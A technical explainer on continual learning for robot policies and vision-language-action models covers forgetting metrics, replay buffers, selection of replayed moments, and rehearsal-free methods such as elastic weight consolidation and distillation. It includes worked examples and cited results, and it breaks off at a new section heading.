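# Replay and Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning in Robots: Forgetting, Privacy, Outdated Behaviour and Safety

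## What is forgetting, and what are the two ways to prevent it?

Continual learning means training one model on tasks or data that arrive in sequence, without full access to the earlier data. Robots need it because manufacturers can't train a household robot in advance for every kitchen it will work in. *Evaluating Continual Learning on a Home Robot* (Powers, Gupta and Paxton, 2023) gives the usual motivating case, in which the owner buys a new appliance and the robot should learn to use it without losing its existing skills. For example, a robot that already empties the dishwasher might be shown how to use a coffee machine a few dozen times and train on those demonstrations overnight. The next morning it could make coffee but miss the handle when it reaches for the dishwasher door.

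Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier skill caused by training on something new. The two broad ways to prevent it are replay, which mixes past experience into the new training, and rehearsal-free methods, which protect the old skill without training on past examples.

### Why new training damages old skills

A robot's policy is the function, today nearly always a neural network, that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. In behaviour cloning the network learns to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In reinforcement learning the robot instead tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, chose cloning for their study of lifelong robot learning because reinforcement learning is hard when the only reward comes from finishing the whole task. After $k$ tasks, the quantity they want to make small is, written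 here for a single time step,

$$J = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D^p}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(o;T^p),a)\big]$$

Here $D^p$ is the set of demonstrations for task $p$, $T^p$ identifies the task, and $\mathcal{L}$ penalises the policy $\pi$ for choosing an action other than the demonstrated action $a$ when it observes $o$. The sum weights all $k$ tasks equally. But when task $k$ arrives, the robot has $D^k$ and little or no data from the earlier tasks. Sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each new task in turn with no protection against forgetting, therefore minimises only the last term of the sum.

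Whether training on a new task harms an old one depends on the angle between two gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to the weights, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the old task's loss. A small training step of size $\eta$ against $g$ changes the old loss by roughly $-\eta\langle g, g_{\text{old}}\rangle$, so the step helps both tasks if the inner product is positive and makes the old task worse if it is negative. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses this sign to detect harmful updates.

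Powers and colleagues taught their robot four tasks, including opening and closing the same toaster oven, and these two show how negative inner products between gradients arise. The camera images are nearly the same in both tasks, but the arm has to move in opposite directions, so the two tasks' gradients conflict on the same weights. The researchers chose such pairs partly because similar observations with conflicting behaviours bring out forgetting efficiently. When the training batch includes both tasks, their gradients balance and the network finds weights that separate the tasks. When it includes only one, no gradient from the other task counters the updates, and their effect accumulates over thousands of small steps.

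The inner-product argument holds only for small steps where the loss surface is smooth, and it is often rough. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes "weight cliffs", regions where even a small change to the weights ruins what the network had learned. He also explains that forgetting is hard to fix because the single set of shared weights that lets a network generalise also lets new learning overwrite old.

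This is the conflict between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (learning new ones). Freezing every weight preserves the old skills perfectly but prevents the robot from learning to use the coffee machine. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the protective algorithms they tested reduced forgetting, but sequential fine-tuning generally learned the new tasks better. When a robot forgets little, the reason may therefore be that it didn't learn much.

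Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), pretrained robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to actions. Their builders usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot demonstrations. A VLA has a lot of general knowledge, but it still needs fine-tuning to perform an unfamiliar task reliably, and that fine-tuning can overwrite both its old skills and some of that knowledge.

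### Keeping the data or protecting the model

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989. As French recounts, they taught a small network the 17 addition facts involving a one, then the 17 involving a two. The network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn two lists of word pairs in succession also forget some of the first list, but gradually. In 1995, Anthony Robins examined two remedies that are still in use. The first was to rehearse old items alongside the new ones. The second, which he called pseudorehearsal, does not require the old items. He fed random inputs to the old network, recorded its outputs, and trained on those input-output pairs as if they were real memories.

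Rehearsal is now usually called replay. The robot keeps a store of past experience, called a replay buffer, and the share of its training batches drawn from that buffer is the replay frequency. Replay addresses the cause of forgetting directly because it restores the missing terms of the sum, though only as a sample. However, somebody must keep the recordings. Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CLARE* that storage limits or privacy may rule this out over a robot's lifetime, that a large buffer uses a lot of memory and computation, and that choosing representative samples is difficult.

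Rehearsal-free methods leave the old terms out of the training and limit how the new term can change the weights. Some penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Others give each new task an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed, and use a router to choose which adapter to run in each situation. A method that stores no past examples is also called exemplar-free.

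Generative replay is exemplar-free but not rehearsal-free. A model produces imitation examples of the old tasks, and the robot trains on those instead of keeping recordings. Robins's random patterns were an early version of this. Powers and colleagues cite a 2021 robot system that worked this way from 15 demonstrations per real-world task, but it had to generate whole new datasets.

Methods that store compressed memories are also hard to classify. Römer and colleagues describe MLR, which discards the images and replays only the numerical features that a frozen encoder extracted from them, and DMPEL, which replays only the past inputs and outputs of its router. Both count as replay because they store data derived from particular past episodes, though this takes up much less space than video. Even CLARE, which stores no past data, keeps small networks fitted to the features of each old task,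 because its router needs them to recognise the task later. A description of what a method keeps is therefore more useful than its label.

### How researchers measure forgetting

Most of the numbers in this field come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. Each task comes with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by a human operator. Each of three ten-task suites varies one thing: where the objects are (LIBERO-Spatial), which object to move (LIBERO-Object), or what to do with the objects (LIBERO-Goal). The remaining hundred tasks mix all three, and ten of the longer ones form a suite called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. In a typical experiment, the policy learns the ten tasks of one suite in order, and the experimenter tests it after each task.

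The results form a table. Here is a made-up one for the household robot with three tasks, where each entry is the share of attempts that succeed:

| Tested after learning | Dishwasher | Counter | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Counter | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Coffee machine | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Average success at the end is the mean of the bottom row, 0.63. The mean of the diagonal, 0.87, measures how well the robot performed each task just after learning it. Papers report both as "success rate".

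Negative backward transfer (NBT) is the average drop in success on a task after later tasks are learned, so lower is better. Write $c_{\tau,k}$ for the success on task $k$ after learning task $\tau$, and $K$ for the number of tasks. For each task, Liu and colleagues' definition comes to the success just after learning it minus the mean success at all later tests:

$$\mathrm{NBT}_k = c_{k,k} - \frac{c_{k+1,k} + \dots + c_{K,k}}{K-k}$$

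For the dishwasher, this is 0.90 minus the mean of 0.60 and 0.30, which is 0.45. For the counter, it is 0.80 − 0.70, or 0.10. The coffee machine has no later task, so its term is undefined. Averaging the two defined terms gives 0.275. Liu and colleagues' formula divides by $K$ instead, which gives 0.18 if the last term counts as zero. With ten tasks, dividing by $K$ gives a result only 10% lower than averaging the defined terms.

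Papers use different signs for forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report backward transfer, where higher is better, so forgetting is negative. Their formula also compares only the final row with the diagonal and ignores the rows between, so flipping the sign of one paper's figure does not always produce the other's. For the table above, their formula gives the mean of −0.60 and −0.10, which is −0.35. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same comparison but subtracts in the opposite order, so forgetting is positive. Powers and colleagues subtract in that order too, but flip the sign for display and call the result "recall".

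Forward transfer, the effect of earlier learning on a new task, has at least three definitions:

- Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take success on a task before any training on it, minus the success of an untrained model. With an untrained score of zero, the table gives the mean of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15.
- Liu and colleagues average success over eleven checkpoints while the robot is learning the task, which rewards speed. A robot that starts at zero, reaches 0.90 by the second checkpoint and stays there scores 0.82. One that gets there only at the last checkpoint scores 0.08.
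- *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares success just after learning with that of a separate model trained on the task alone. If separate models reached 0.85 on the counter and 0.80 on the coffee machine, forward transfer would be 0.025.

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the VLA π0 on LIBERO-Object one task after another, with no protection against forgetting. They report a success rate of 0.910 and an NBT of 0.696, so pretraining alone did not preserve the old skills. The success rate is almost certainly the diagonal mean, since a robot that forgot that much could hardly finish at 0.910.

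NBT also means little without the success rate, because a weak policy can score well by having little to forget. A policy that succeeds one time in ten can lose at most ten percentage points. In another experiment, the same researchers trained π0 with replay, once from its pretrained weights and once from scratch. Average NBT was almost identical, at −0.032 and −0.039, but the success rates were 0.863 and 0.655.

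A network that scores zero on an old skill may still retain some of it. French describes a "savings" test, which measures how quickly a network relearns what it seems to have lost. Some networks that failed every old item relearned very quickly, although later work found deeper forgetting.

Filling in the full table on physical robots takes a lot of time and labour. With ten tasks, the entries used to calculate NBT alone require 54 evaluations, each with several attempts and someone to reset the scene. Powers and colleagues tested only the task just learned and the one about to start, then tested every task once at the end. They did not run an untrained policy for comparison because it might have damaged the robot or its surroundings.

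### Three kinds of change

All these metrics are based on the assumption that an old task stays worth doing in the old way. This is built into LIBERO, where the goal of each task, the robot's body and the physics around it never change. In homes, these things can change, and it matters a lot which kind of change has occurred.

The simplest case is a new task. A robot learns to use a coffee machine but still has to empty the dishwasher. If it gets worse at emptying the dishwasher, that loss is simply harmful, and negative backward transfer (NBT) measures it correctly.

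A household may instead want an old task done differently. For example, a robot may have learned to put the cleaning fluid under the sink, but the family now has a toddler and wants it on the top shelf. The old recordings have become stale data, stored experience that no longer matches the robot, its surroundings or what is wanted of it. Putting the bottle under the sink has become outdated behaviour, meaning behaviour that was once correct but is now wrong or unsafe. Forgetting is partly desirable here, because the robot should forget the destination but remember the grasp. On the old test, however, a robot that switches perfectly would appear to have forgotten the task. Its score might fall from 0.90 to zero, giving an NBT of 0.90 on that task, while a robot that kept putting the bottle within the child's reach would get a perfect NBT of zero.

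*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism that the usual metrics rarely separate constructive from destructive adaptation. It argues that a measure of forgetting should not count a justified change of belief as a loss, and notes that a learner can hold outdated beliefs and still perform well. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (Yash, Roy and Bhattacharjee, 2026) goes further and treats the controlled suppression of obsolete knowledge as a benefit. The paper is about business software agents rather than robots, and it proposes its scheme as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

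In the third case, an old condition goes away and later returns. If the toddler is a visiting grandchild, the bottle may belong under the sink again next week. A robot's own body can also change and change back, as when someone attaches a load and later removes it. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated walking robots whose motors weakened either permanently or intermittently. Training on only the most recent experience helped when the change was permanent and hurt when the motors kept returning to their original strength.

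At the time of the change, the two situations can look exactly alike. Yang and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on predicting whether the old data will become useful again, which may not be clear from the data collected so far. Yash and colleagues propose testing learners on a sequence of environments that returns to the first: $E_1$, $E_2$, $E_3$, then $E_1$ again. A good learner would stop using its knowledge of $E_1$ while that knowledge was harmful, then recover it when $E_1$ returned. The standard LIBERO sequence trains on each task only once, and Powers and colleagues assume the same in their real-robot experiment, so neither experiment can test for that recovery.

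## How does replay work, and how much old data does it need?

Replay changes the robot's training data but not its network or learning rule. A few old recordings can be enough, depending on how often the robot trains on them and which moments they contain.

### The algorithm step by step

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, use a version that is short enough to follow line by line:

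1. The robot trains on its first task as usual, since it has nothing to replay yet.
2. The program picks some of that task's episodes at random and puts them in the replay buffer. An episode is one complete demonstration.
3. During each later task, every training step starts with a weighted coin toss. With probability $f$, the replay frequency, the whole batch comes from the buffer. Otherwise it comes from the new task.
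4. When the task ends, the program adds some of its episodes to the buffer and deletes some older ones to make room.

Over many steps, training on task $k$ therefore minimises

$$L = (1-f)\,\mathbb{E}_{D^k}[\ell] + f\,\mathbb{E}_{B}[\ell]$$

where $\ell$ is the cloning loss, $D^k$ the new demonstrations and $B$ the buffer. This isn't the equal weighting of all tasks that the robot would ideally minimise. With five tasks, equal weights would require $f = 0.8$. Zhu and colleagues use 0.2, which gives the new task 80% of the training and each of the four old tasks 5%.

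Such a small share can work because the robot starts from weights that already perform the old tasks. The gradient of the old loss is close to zero at first, so replay has almost no effect. As new training moves the weights away, the old gradient grows and pulls them back. At $f = 0.2$, the old and new gradients balance when the old one is four times as large as the new one and points the opposite way. If the network can perform both tasks, both gradients shrink towards zero and the exact share matters less. But the old gradient is computed only from recordings in the buffer, so with a tiny buffer the network can fit those few recordings perfectly while getting worse at everything they leave out.

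The simplest way to fill the buffer is an equal quota per task. Zhu and colleagues had 500 demonstrations of each one-armed task and set the buffer to 20%. After the first task it holds 100 episodes. After the second it holds 50 of each, then 33, 25 and finally 20, so the total stays at about 100. While the robot learns its fifth task, it has 25 recordings of each earlier one, or 5% of the original demonstrations. (The paper's main text defines the 20% as a share of all episodes, which would make the buffer five times larger. Its algorithm and worked example both give the smaller number.)

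Equal quotas require knowing where one task ends and the next begins, but reservoir sampling doesn't. The program stores the first $M$ items it receives. After that, it stores the $n$th item with probability $M/n$, overwriting a random old one. An item already in the buffer stays with probability $(n-1)/n$, so its overall chance of being in the buffer falls from $M/(n-1)$ to $M/n$, the same as for the new item. The buffer is therefore always a uniform random sample of everything so far. The drawback is that a task with 500 demonstrations gets, on average, ten times the space of a task with 50.

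A higher replay frequency $f$ also makes training longer. To keep 4,000 steps on new data, Zhu and colleagues run $4{,}000/(1-f)$ steps in total, which is 5,000 at $f = 0.2$ and 8,000 at $f = 0.5$.

Dark experience replay, which Pietro Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020, saves the network's raw output $z$ along with each example $x$ when the example enters the buffer. Later training adds a penalty $\alpha\lVert h(x) - z\rVert^2$ for moving the current output $h(x)$ away from $z$. In image classification, where the method began, the saved output contains the network's score for every class, while a label gives only the correct class. A variant called DER++ also trains on the stored label. Dark experience replay resembles Robins's pseudorehearsal but uses real inputs instead of random ones.

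For a robot, the saved output would be the action the old policy would have taken, including mistakes that a good demonstration does not contain. Many VLAs also produce an action by gradually refining random noise, so the program would have to save the noise too. The robot experiments below all use plain replay or change how it selects examples.

### Ten tasks on real arms

Zhu and colleagues used two six-jointed arms and four cameras. People steered the arms by remote control to record 4,000 demonstrations. Each of the five one-armed tasks (stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box) had 500 demonstrations. Each of the five two-armed tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a bag into a box and closing the lids, had 300. The policy was π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence with about 2.7 billion weights, all of which training could change.

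Each task was scored from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress. For example, reaching the bowl earns a quarter of the marks on the bowl-stacking task, so a score of 20 doesn't mean one success in five. The "change" columns below give backward transfer, so negative numbers mean forgetting.

| Training | One arm: final score | One arm: change | Two arms: final score | Two arms: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
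| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| Replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

With sequential fine-tuning, the robot learned each task well but forgot earlier tasks as it learned later ones. Judging from the figures, it averaged 99 on the first four one-armed tasks just after learning each of them, and 18 on the same tasks at the end. With replay, its scores did not fall on average.

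Replay also beat joint training, which uses all the data at once and is usually treated as the upper limit. Both used 24,000 training steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicts between gradients when a network learns every skill at the same time. On the one-armed tasks, nearly all of the gap comes from the button task, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100. Without that task, joint training averages 94.9 and replay 96.5. The two-armed result is more convincing because replay led on all five tasks.

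Replay also beat the separate models, mostly because of the towel task, where a model trained only on towels scored 52 and the replay model finished at 96. These results all come from a single random seed. A drop of 70 or 80 points is far too large to blame on chance, but replay's lead over joint training needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Before training, the program rescales the recorded movements to a standard range, and how it does this had a large effect. If it computes a new range for each task, the same network output means a different movement in each one, and the old recordings become inconsistent with the new ones. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by computing the range from the first task and keeping it for all the others. They note that this works only if the first task covers enough movement. A household robot that first learned to press a button would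 probably need a wider range than that task provides.

In the last experiment, the robot learned all ten tasks in a sequence that alternated between one arm and two. With $f = 0.2$, its two-armed skills got much worse when it moved on to one-armed tasks. The proposed explanation is that one-armed training suppresses the network's outputs for the idle arm. Zhu and colleagues raised $f$ to 0.3 and drew two-armed recordings twice as often as one-armed ones, so two-armed replay made up 20% of all batches. Average backward transfer was then −2.7. They changed both settings together, so it isn't clear whether the two-armed tasks needed a larger share of the replay or more replay overall.

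### How many recordings, and how often?

Zhu and colleagues also varied the buffer size and the replay frequency separately on the one-armed tasks. The second column here follows from their algorithm.

| Buffer setting | Recordings of each old task during the fifth task | Replay frequency | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 0.2 | −8.95 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.2 | +0.25 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.2 | +1.50 |
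| 20% | 25 | 0.05 | −21.1 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.1 | −8.75 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.5 | +8.68 |

A robot that kept one recording of each old task and replayed them in a fifth of its training batches forgot less than a robot that kept 25 recordings of each task but replayed them in only a twentieth of its batches. In this setting, replaying old data often mattered more than storing a lot of it.

The largest gain on old tasks, +8.68, came at $f = 0.5$, but Zhu and colleagues found that so much replay made the robot worse at learning new tasks, and they chose 0.2 as the best compromise. The size of the gain is itself weak evidence of poorer learning. Scores stop at 100, so old tasks can gain 8.68 points on average only if they averaged 91.3 or less when the robot first learned them.

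*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports a similar sweep in simulation, with more models. It compares two pretrained VLAs of about three billion weights, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with three policies of 15 to 26 million weights whose action networks had no robot pretraining. The buffer held 10, 100 or 1,000 moments from each old task, or roughly 0.2%, 2% and 20% of the data. A moment (the paper's term is "transition") is a single time step with its images and action. These are the average NBT figures for LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal:

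| Policy | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.583 | 0.117 | 0.001 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.747 | 0.184 | 0.016 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.780 | 0.520 | 0.102 |
| Small transformer | 0.710 | 0.463 | 0.262 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.189 |

The paper's introduction claims that replay often achieves "zero forgetting" with little data and gives 2% as the example. Its results section, however, reports an NBT of around 0.1 to 0.2 for the VLAs at 2%, which matches the table. The introduction seems to generalise from the best cases. π0 on LIBERO-Object reached 0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.072, which is indistinguishable from zero, but no other combination at 2% came that close. On the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, NBT at 2% was 0.229 for π0 and 0.525 for GR00T. Average forgetting came near zero only with the 20% buffer. With a 2% buffer, these VLAs lost between a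 seventh and a fifth of their old success on the three easier suites.

The percentages in the two studies aren't comparable. In the simulations, a 2% buffer stores 100 scattered moments per task, grows with each new task, and supplies half of the training data. On the real arms, a 2% buffer holds two whole episodes by the fifth task and supplies a fifth of the batches.

The evidence that pretraining makes small buffers work is also weaker than the table suggests. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal with 1,000 stored moments in total, or about 110 per old task by the end. π0.5's NBT was 0.12, close to π0's 0.153 on the same suite with 100 per task. But the small diffusion policy that Du and colleagues trained from scratch scored 0.05, while the one in the other study scored 0.714. When the buffer held 1% of the old data,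 π0.5 again forgot more than their small policy, at 0.45 against 0.18. The two small policies differed in design and training, and neither paper identifies which difference explains the gap in their scores.

Pretraining did help the model relearn a forgotten task. After a π0 had learned another task, its vision and language part was retrained on the old one. It regained its peak success in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while the small transformer needed 33% to 187%. This retraining used the old task's full dataset, so it helps only if someone has kept the recordings.

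### Which moments are worth keeping?

Random selection treats every moment as equally useful, but forgetting is very uneven. Du and colleagues measured how much each new task in LIBERO-Goal damaged each old one. The five worst pairs caused an average drop of about 20 percentage points, while the other 75 caused almost none. For example, the robot first learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl. After it learned to put the bowl on the plate, it would reach for the bowl when asked to move the cheese. The scenes look alike but require different movements, as with the toaster oven in the earlier home-robot experiment.

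Du and colleagues use the term "memory anchors" for the old moments that best guard against such mix-ups. To find them before training on a new task, they:

1. pick out the new moments that the current policy encodes much like old ones;
2. keep those where the policy's predicted action is far from the demonstrated one;
3. retrieve the old moments that most resemble them.

They then removed the top 10% of anchors from the old data and drew a buffer of the usual size from the rest. On LIBERO-Goal, the small policy's NBT rose from 0.05 to 0.40, although it still learned new tasks equally well. The same removal raised π0.5's NBT from 0.12 to 0.35. Since the buffer size did not change, the removed anchors must have mattered far more than average moments.

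The benefit of adding anchors was smaller than the harm from removing them. When anchors filled 10% of a small buffer, forgetting on the six worst pairs of tasks in each suite fell by 63%. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because Du and colleagues chose the pairs that had done worst with random replay, some of which would have improved on a second run anyway. Average NBT fell from 0.18 to 0.11 on LIBERO-Goal, but it changed little or not at all on the other three suites, where the scenes or objects differ more between tasks.

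A real robot arm was trained to open three similar jars, one by turning the lid counterclockwise, one by turning it clockwise and one by lifting it straight off. With random replay, the robot turned the clockwise jar the wrong way in 15 of 20 attempts just after learning it. With anchors it did so in 3 of 20, and overall success at the end was 1.7 times higher. In an early version, the lighting accidentally differed slightly between jars, and random replay worked very well, presumably because the network could tell the tasks apart by the light. The errors appeared once the lighting was the same, which supports the explanation.

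The small buffer reduces the number of recordings the robot trains on, but someone still has to store the full archive because the method searches all the old data at the start of every task.

*PHASER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead selects frames by stage of the movement. If a stage takes up $d_p$ of a demonstration's $D$ frames, random sampling gives it about $B\,d_p/D$ of the frames in a buffer of size $B$. In the LIBERO task of turning on a stove, reaching for the knob takes 85% of the time and twisting it takes 15%, so a randomly sampled buffer of 110 frames would hold about 94 of the reach and 16 of the twist. PHASER gives each stage an equal quota of 55 frames, since the task fails if the robot can't twist the knob, however well it reaches.

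It then decides how often to replay each stored stage. Let $S$ measure how similar the old and new situations are in images and instructions, and let $D^A$ run from 0 for identical movements to 1 for opposite ones. The priority is

$$U = S\,\big(D^A - \gamma(1 - D^A)\big)$$

With the default $\gamma = 0.5$, the score is positive once $D^A$ exceeds one third, provided the situations are similar. Stages that look like the new task but need a different movement score high. This is close to the rule Du and colleagues use, but PHASER scores only what is already in the buffer, so it doesn't need the full archive.

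With OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with seven billion weights, final success rose from 77.6% with ordinary replay to 87.8% on LIBERO-Goal, and from 54.6% to 85.8% on the ten long tasks. Two smaller VLAs also improved on both suites. When the priorities were used without the equal quotas, success on the long tasks fell to 23.4%, because replay concentrated on a few stages and neglected the rest. On one of the smaller VLAs, Chen and colleagues also tested removing the opening stage of every task from the buffer and giving its space to the other stages. Success fell from 48.6% to 16.0%, below the 31.4% of ordinary replay, and five of the ten tasks dropped to zero.

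The explanation that short stages degrade most is less well supported than these results. Under ordinary replay, the error at each stage showed no trend with the stage's length. Some stages degraded much more than others, and the quotas prevented the worst cases. The quotas also depend on sensible boundaries between stages, which a person can mark in under five minutes per task. Marking them automatically worked about as well in most tests, but with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal it reached only 63.6%, worse than ordinary replay.

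A replay buffer should therefore cover every stage of every old task first, then use any extra space for moments that the robot could confuse with parts of the new task.

### When more replay stops helping

In *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) study the limits of replay mathematically. They use linear regression with $p$ weights, $n$ new examples per task and $s$ stored ones, and assume that each task has its own ideal weights. They conclude that more replay can hinder new learning and doesn't always improve memory.

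The claim about memory needs care. He and colleagues measure it as the error on an old task at the end minus the error just after learning it. For two identical tasks without noise, ideal weights of length one and more weights than examples, their formula reduces to

$$\mathcal{M} = (1-r)^2 - (1-r), \qquad r = \frac{n+s}{p}$$

A negative value means improvement. The improvement is largest at $r = 1/2$ and then shrinks, which is the limit they describe. But the final error, $(1-r)^2$, keeps falling as $s$ grows, and the improvement shrinks only because the starting error was already lower. NBT has the same weakness.

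For models with fewer weights than examples, they conclude that "rehearsal no longer contributes to memorability". This is hard to reconcile with the training rule they define. For example, a model might have one weight, whose ideal value is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one. With equal numbers of old and new examples and no noise, least squares sets the weight to about 0.5, so the squared error on the old task is 0.25. With nine old examples for every new one, the weight is about 0.1 and the error is 0.01. Their formula gives an error of 1 in both cases, so it isn't a good guide to how large a replay buffer should be.

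Their claim about new learning has better support. In an image-classification experiment with 20 tasks, the error on the newest task was 1.01 without replay, 1.05 with a 5% buffer, 1.12 with 10% and 1.27 with 50%. In their theory, a larger buffer also gives the old data more weight, because each stored example adds a term to the loss. A robot's designers can separate buffer size from this weight by fixing the replay frequency, as Zhu and colleagues did. In that study, larger buffers improved retention at every step, and the higher replay frequency, not the larger buffers, impaired new learning.

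Du and colleagues found the same trade-off with the jars. With 1,000 random moments in the buffer, the robot learned to turn the clockwise lid but forgot how to turn the counterclockwise one. With 5,000, it remembered the counterclockwise lid but could no longer learn the clockwise one. When anchors supplied part of the 5,000, the robot could turn both lids.

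## How can a robot keep its skills without old data?

Without the old recordings, a robot can't directly check whether new training is damaging an old skill, so rehearsal-free methods need a substitute for that check. They can record which weights mattered for old skills, copy the old model's outputs, give each task its own weights, or train in a way that changes the model very little.

### Penalising changes to important weights

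Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ holds the weights after training on the old task, $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ is to that task, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

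The penalty stands in for the missing old loss. Because the old loss is nearly flat at $\theta^*$, the damage from a small change depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. The Fisher information approximates this curvature and needs only first derivatives:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

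To compute $F_i$, the program takes an old input $x$, draws an output $y$ from the trained network, and measures how fast the log-probability of $y$ changes as weight $i$ changes. It squares the result and averages over many inputs. For a policy that predicts an average action with a fixed amount of noise, $F_i$ is large if a small change in the weight would change how the robot's arm moves in the old situations.

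For example, take a network with two weights, both zero after the old task, with $F_1 = 10$ and $F_2 = 0.1$. The new task is solved when the weights add up to one, so its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2$. Sequential fine-tuning moves both weights to 0.5, which raises the old loss by about 1.26. EWC with $\lambda = 1$ moves them to 0.009 and 0.90, which nearly solves the new task and raises the old loss by only 0.04.

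This works because the new task had a solution close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that such solutions are likely in large networks, where many settings of the weights perform equally well. But if the new task needed the first weight itself to equal one, EWC would stop it at 0.09, and the robot would keep the old skill without learning the new one.

In their first experiment, a network learned to classify handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. EWC learned each new shuffle and kept the old ones, while penalizing changes to every weight equally left the network too little freedom to learn the second task. They then trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, capping the score for each game at one, which represented human-level play. The agent's total score stayed below one without EWC, but with EWC it learned several games, though it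 did worse than ten separate networks.

One reason for that gap is that EWC rates some weights as unimportant when they do matter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only to the weights that $F$ rated as irrelevant. This should not have changed an agent's score, but it lowered the score as much as noise that also changed weights with small positive ratings. EWC also treats each weight separately. If an old skill depends on the sum of two weights, raising both by one does twice the damage the formula predicts.

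The results also depend on how the program estimates $F$. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five methods. Popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so a gradient of +3 and one of −3 cancel out and the weight looks unimportant. On five image-classification tasks, this shortcut reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the exact calculation and 69.5% without EWC. On an easier set of tasks, the shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did, so van de Ven warns against copying $\lambda$ from another paper.

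### Copying the old model's outputs

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, use it to make a network imitate its own earlier self:

1. Before training on the new task, run the old network on the new images and record its outputs for the old tasks.
2. Add output units for the new task and train only those, with all other weights fixed.
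3. Train the whole network to give the correct answers on the new task while still producing the recorded outputs for the old ones.

The last step minimises

$$L = L_{\text{new}} - \lambda_o \sum_i y'_i \log \hat{y}'_i$$

where $y'$ comes from the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}'$ from the current ones. The primes mean that the program first takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely answers count for more. These answers carry information about which categories the old network found similar.

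The method resembles Robins's pseudorehearsal but uses the new task's images instead of random inputs. It assumes that those images exercise the old skill. Li and Hoiem started with a network that classified 57.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After it learned a second set of everyday photographs, its ImageNet accuracy was 56.2%. After it learned handwritten digits instead, its ImageNet accuracy fell to 49.8%, because matching the old outputs on pictures of digits does little to preserve the recognition of dogs or cars. Plain fine-tuning on the digits lowered it to 47.0%.

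Errors can also build up over a long sequence of tasks. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the teacher as a saved copy of the model after its most recent task, so by the tenth task the robot would be imitating a model that had accumulated errors over nine rounds of training.

Li and Hoiem's method is also harder to apply to a robot policy, because their network has separate outputs for each task, while a VLA uses the same action outputs for every task. A designer could show the old model images of the coffee machine with the instruction "open the dishwasher", and train the new model to copy the old model's response. But those images would not show the dishwasher's handle, which the robot needs to remember how to grasp.

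### Giving each task its own weights

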